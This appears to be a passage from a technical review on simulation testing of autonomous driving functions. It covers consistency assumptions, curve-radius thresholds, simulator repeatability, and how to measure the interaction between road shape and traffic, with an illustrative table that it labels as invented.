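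Traffic tests provide some evidence that combinations of factors matter. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) found that failures rarely came from one extreme value. In one scenario, failures happened when another vehicle was within 3.3 metres and the relative speed was low. In another, they happened even with more than 30 seconds to collision. A tester who pushed one factor at a time to its extreme could easily have missed these failures.

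### Two assumptions about driving functions

A tester has to assume that the driving function behaves consistently to draw conclusions about untested cases. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li and colleagues name two assumptions that most test methods make without checking. The first, rationality, is that a driving function that passes a hard test also passes easier ones. The second, determinacy, is that a function that completes a manoeuvre can also complete it when the test starts from any point along the way.

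On the same road, test A is harder than test B if every manoeuvre that is safe in A is also safe in B. For example, if a car can safely merge when an approaching vehicle is 30 metres away, the same manoeuvre is safe when that vehicle is 40 metres away. A rational driving function that passes at 30 metres therefore also passes at 40.

Li and colleagues checked both assumptions on eight open driving functions, using merges, lane changes and two kinds of junction. Each percentage in the table is a share of the tests of that type.

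| Driving function | Design | Unsafe in a test easier than one it had passed | Determinate when braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Modular | Lane change, 3.9% | No |
| Autoware | Modular | None found | No |
| Carla | Modular | None found | No |
| LGSVL | Modular | None found | Yes |
| InterFuser | End-to-end | Merge, 1.7%; lane change, 3.8% | No |
| MILE | End-to-end | Junction with traffic lights, 7.3% | No |
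| Transfuser | End-to-end | Merge, 4.2% | No |
| LMDrive | End-to-end | Merge, 4.9% | No |

All four end-to-end systems broke the rationality assumption, compared with one of the four modular systems. The table may understate this difference, because MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive made no progress in any of the lane-change tests and so had no passes there that a failure on an easier test could contradict.

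For the same reason, a rational system can still be unsafe. LGSVL behaved consistently at traffic lights because it was unsafe from every starting state. At junctions with yield signs, the modular systems misjudged whether they could go first in 47.5% to 61.2% of tests, only slightly less often than three of the end-to-end systems (60.3% to 71.5%).

*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) attributes the irrational behaviour to a lack of robust common-sense reasoning in current AI. This explanation is plausible, but the tests measured only what the cars did.

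Determinacy failed for almost every system, whatever its design. With a constant deceleration b, slowing from speed v₁ to v₂ takes a distance of (v₁² − v₂²)/(2b). At 5 m/s², a car stopping from 30 m/s needs 90 metres. It slows to 27.5 m/s in the first 14.4 metres and stops in the other 75.6, the same distance it would need if the test had started at 27.5 m/s. But Apollo needed 26.0 metres more when it started at 27.5 m/s than when it had slowed to that speed from 30 m/s, and Autoware needed 22.1 metres more. A car at that speed covers 26 metres in about one second, so part of the difference may be the time the controller takes to begin braking hard.

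Acceleration was inconsistent in all eight systems. In one test, the Carla driving function started at 5.0 m/s and safely crossed ahead of an approaching vehicle. Li and colleagues then started a new test from a point partway through that drive, with the same speeds and distances. This time the car accelerated more gently and the two vehicles collided.

Placing a car at the entrance to a bend at 50 km/h may therefore give a different result from letting it drive up to the same bend. Like the Aachen prototype's trouble on combined roads and PGDrive's result for maps with several blocks, this is a reason to be careful about extending results from single bends to whole roads.

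### What a critical radius assumes

The definition of a harder test works for lane width, because any path that stays inside a 3-metre lane also stays inside a 4-metre lane with the same centre line. It does not work directly for curve radius, because a path that follows a 100-metre bend would run off a 200-metre bend. A tester can still rank bends by the sideways acceleration they require at a given speed, but that ranking may not match their difficulty for a learned policy. The policy may have been trained on thousands of 15-metre street corners and hardly any 80-metre bends.

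A critical radius, like those the Aachen group derived for each lane width, is useful only if the driving function stops failing above it. Suppose a policy fails at 60, 80 and 100 metres, passes at every tested radius from 120 to 180 metres, and fails again at 200. Reporting a critical radius of 100 metres would hide the failure at 200 metres, while reporting 200 metres would rule out many bends the policy can drive. The tester should report the results at every radius and test well above the apparent threshold.

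In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby estimate such thresholds with a fitted curve. Applied to bends, the probability of passing at radius x would be

P(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(x − x*))),

where x* is the radius at which the policy passes half its runs and β is how steeply the curve rises. They also resample the runs to calculate how uncertain x* is. Half is far from safe, though. If x* is 100 metres and β is 0.1 per metre, the policy does not pass 99% of its runs until the radius reaches 146 metres. The curve can only rise, too, so it would smooth over the failure at 200 metres in the example.

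Their experiments varied obstacles and gaps in traffic, but they show how often a single threshold makes sense. Between two parked cars, the learned driver TFv6 had a clear threshold of 2.84 metres, the width at which it passed without contact in half its runs, and it stopped every time the gap was too narrow. When a vending machine and two waste bins stood near the lane, TFv6 did not proceed in 20 of 36 runs, including some where nothing was in the lane. It passed every run only when the objects intruded the furthest. A tester who started with that hardest case would have wrongly assumed that TFv6 could handle the easier ones.

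Thresholds also depended on what formed the gap. SimLingo drove cleanly through a 2.44-metre gap between a vending machine and street barriers, but needed 3.38 metres between parked cars. Similarly, a critical lane width measured beside a grass verge may not apply beside a guardrail.

### Calculating what happens between tests

Instead of assuming what a network does between two tests, a developer can sometimes calculate it. In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher did this for small networks that steer a simulated car from camera images at a steady 20 mph. At many positions along a road, they captured one image in clear conditions and another in fog, at night or in low sun. They defined the images in between as

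x(s) = x_clear + s·(x_condition − x_clear), with s from 0 to 1.

A program then used the network's weights to calculate limits that the steering could not exceed for any value of s. It calculated these separately for 16 narrow ranges of s, because narrower ranges give tighter limits.

To decide how much steering error was acceptable, Ghalan and colleagues used the car's motion. A constant error of Δδ that lasts for a time T moves a car with speed v and wheelbase L sideways by about

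y = v²T²·Δδ / (2L).

The car had 0.67 metres to spare on each side, and T was set to 1.85 seconds based on earlier drives. The largest acceptable error, averaged along the route, was therefore about 0.84 degrees.

On a main city road, a network trained only in clear conditions seemed acceptable at full strength, with an average error of 69% of the limit in fog and 37% in low sun. The worst errors came at intermediate strengths, reaching 101% of the limit at s = 0.41 in fog and 187% at s = 0.60 in low sun. A tester who calculated the error only for the captured images would have approved the network in both conditions. On the other road, a highway, no single intermediate strength was worse than full strength.

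In simulated drives on the city road, this network left its lane on every lap in fog and in low sun. Ghalan and colleagues attribute these failures to the intermediate strengths, but the laps took place at full strength, where the calculated error was within the limit, so something else must have contributed. Nobody has yet run laps at the intermediate strengths, and a blend of a clear image and a foggy one may not look like light fog.

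The blending is also the main obstacle to using this method for road shape. Averaging an image of a 30-metre bend with one of a 50-metre bend produces a double exposure, not a 40-metre bend. For a planner that receives the road as coordinates, a developer could make the radius the unknown, which seems more promising. The method is also limited by network size, because the calculation takes longer for larger networks. The largest network here had about 102,000 units that the calculation has to bound.

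The two roads also gave different results in fog. Networks trained only in clear conditions held their lane on the highway but not on the city road, whose tightest bends had radii of 22 to 27 metres, compared with 45 to 63 metres on the highway. After ruling out network size, image resolution and an unlucky training run, Ghalan and colleagues attribute the difference to the road. Its shape may be the cause, but the roads also look different and each had its own networks, and two roads are too few to separate these effects.

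### Running the same test again

Before extending a result to other roads, a tester should know whether it repeats on the same road. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found significant variation in CARLA between tests that started identically. Bulat and colleagues ran one scenario five times with the same traffic seed and got two different driving scores, 53.7 and 32.2. The runs matched exactly until a collision, after which the simulated physics diverged. In this case, a record of whether the car hit anything would have been more repeatable than the score.

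Road tests have the same problem on a smaller scale. In *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software*, 1% to 5% of the tests gave inconsistent results, depending on the definition of a failure, and the researchers excluded them from their data. However, a road on which a car sometimes passes and sometimes fails is probably close to the driving function's limit, and testers need such roads to locate a critical radius. Birchler and colleagues point out that inconsistent tests are a nuisance in everyday development, because a random failure can hold up a software change that has nothing wrong with it.

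The driving function can also make results vary. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) ran a hard-braking scenario three times with each of two drivers. The rule-based driver's speed profile was exactly the same each time, while those of the driver trained by reinforcement learning differed substantially. Three runs of one scenario are limited evidence about learned policies in general, but they suggest that testers should repeat each test more times for such policies.

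Retraining a policy adds more variation. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), the rate of catastrophic failures differed by about 7 to 8 percentage points between two sets of MetaDrive experiments with the same method, a difference that chance could produce. At the easiest level, the rate for individual trained versions ranged from 8% to 50%. Comparing one trained version on two roads avoids this variation.

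### The car's own motion is not traffic

The tests that vary the road mostly leave out other vehicles, so a developer also has to know whether the results hold in traffic. *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics* (Crespo-Rodriguez, Birchler and colleagues, 2026) doesn't answer this, because its simulated drives included no other vehicles. It combined "static" and "dynamic" features of 6,122 drives from the SensoDat collection, half of which had ended with the car outside its lane. The static features describe the road, such as its length and the angles of its bends. The dynamic features describe the car's own motion, such as how much it steered and how often its stability control switched on.

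Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues used instance space analysis, a method that places every test on a two-dimensional map so that tests with similar features are close together and failures are separated from passes as clearly as possible. The method selected ten of 200 features. Failures clustered where long straight stretches led into sharp bends, consistent with what Güllü and colleagues had found for the same simulator.

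They then trained programs to predict failures. The table gives the results for the best type of program on drives not used in training. The F1 score combines the share of predicted failures that occurred with the share of failures that the program predicted. A perfect score is 1.

| Features used | F1 score | Available before the drive? |
|---|---|---|
| Car's motion | 0.783 | No |
| Road | 0.889 | Yes |
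| Both | 0.936 | No |

Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues present the combined features as a way to predict results without running the tests. But how much a car steers on a road is known only after it has driven there, so a tester who wants to skip a simulation can use only the road features. The road features alone still score well, at 0.889, which supports using road shape to choose tests for this driving function. The higher score for the combined features does not show that the two sets interact, since each can add information independently.

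### How the road changes an encounter

Road and traffic interact if the effect of one depends on the other. There is a physical reason to expect this, because a tyre shares its limited grip between turning and braking. With a friction coefficient of 0.7, a car on a straight road can brake at up to 6.9 m/s². If it is turning with a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s², only about 4.7 m/s² remains for braking. A sudden stop ahead is therefore more dangerous in a tight bend, however good the driving function is.

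The road can also hide traffic. Ponn and colleagues use the position and range of a car's sensors to calculate how another road user could approach while staying as hard to detect as possible. They then work out the road layout that makes this approach possible. The resulting motorway bend might be easy to drive without traffic, and the other vehicle might be easy to detect on a straight road.

Changing the road also changes how the other vehicles move, which makes it harder to keep the traffic the same. *TerrainForge* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) edited the height of roads in reconstructed real drives and replayed each vehicle's estimated braking and acceleration on the new surface. It compared recalculating the surrounding vehicles' movements with keeping their recorded paths. Across 18 episodes, the largest difference in each episode between the two methods' predicted distances to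 the car ahead had a median of 1.52 metres on crests and 1.41 metres in dips. A tester therefore has to choose between keeping the other cars' positions and keeping their drivers' braking and acceleration. No driving function reacted to the changes in these replays, so they show only how the road affects vehicle movement and don't test how a policy copes.

Comparisons of driving functions often change both the road and the traffic. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two CARLA benchmarks, one in towns new to the policies and one in their training towns. The new towns are easier because they have less traffic, so higher scores there don't show that policies drive better on unfamiliar roads.

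*Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic Scenarios at Road Junctions* (2024) comes closer to deliberately varying both the road and the traffic. In its tests, Transfuser drove straight across a junction from different approaches, and the most common outcome differed between them. Transfuser was better at avoiding vehicles that followed an incoming lane than those that crossed its path, perhaps because crossing vehicles were rare in its training data. But the number of paths the other vehicles took, and the paths themselves, also differed between approaches, so more than the road's shape changed.

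Another option is to treat road layout as one more category in combinatorial testing, as *ComOpT* (2021) does. A drive straight ahead on a straight road in sunshine might be followed by a U-turn at a T-junction in rain, which adds three new pairs of categories. This ensures that each type of road occurs with each manoeuvre, but it does not measure an interaction, because the weather and the manoeuvre change along with the road.

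### Four tests instead of two

Gerstenecker and colleagues compared each changed route with an equivalent situation at the same place. A tester could extend this comparison to measure how road shape and traffic interact. This takes four tests, on a gentle bend and a tight bend, each with and without a car braking ahead. The table shows invented failure rates for a modular system and a learned policy, with 200 runs per test.

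| Test | Modular system | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle bend, empty road | 1% | 1% |
| Tight bend, empty road | 4% | 4% |
| Gentle bend, car brakes ahead | 3% | 3% |
| Tight bend, car brakes ahead | 6% | 18% |

The interaction is the increase in failure rate that the braking car causes on the tight bend, minus the increase it causes on the gentle one. For the modular system this is (6 − 4) − (3 − 1) = 0 percentage points, and for the learned policy it is (18 − 4) − (3 − 1) = 12. A developer who tested bends and traffic separately would see only the first three rows, where the two systems have the same failure rates.

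If the runs are independent, the 95% margin of error is about 6.6 points for the learned policy's interaction and 5.1 for the modular system's, so 200 runs per test are enough to detect a difference this large. With 50 runs per test, the learned policy's margin would be about 13 points and the result would be inconclusive.

The tester should decide in advance whether to measure the interaction as a ratio or in percentage points. Suppose a braking car triples the failure rate on every road, from 1% to 3% on the gentle bend and from 4% to 12% on the tight one. The ratio is the same on both bends, so it shows no interaction, but the increase is 6 percentage points larger on the tight bend. Percentage points are better for safety because they measure the additional failures.

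A rule-based driver with exact information should drive the same tests, as on an empty road, because limited grip may make the last test impossible for any driver. The braking car should start slowing at the same distance and speed in both bends, and the tester should record whether the bend hides the car.

Passing what seems the hardest test, a tight bend with traffic, doesn't show that a policy can handle the rest. That inference would again assume rationality, and traffic can make a bend easier. A policy that follows a slower car into a bend enters it at a suitable speed and can copy the other car's path. On an empty road, it has to choose its own speed and path. Adding a vehicle can also change a policy's decision when it shouldn't. Li and colleagues found that LMDrive merged ahead of a vehicle 35 metres away, but waited when a second vehicle followed 10 metres behind the first. Tests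 on empty roads are therefore worth running even for a policy that will always drive in traffic.

The example takes 1,600 runs for the two systems, or about 27 hours at one minute per run. Pairing each of six road parameters with each of six traffic parameters in this way would take 57,600 runs, which is 40 days on one simulator or less than ten hours on a hundred.
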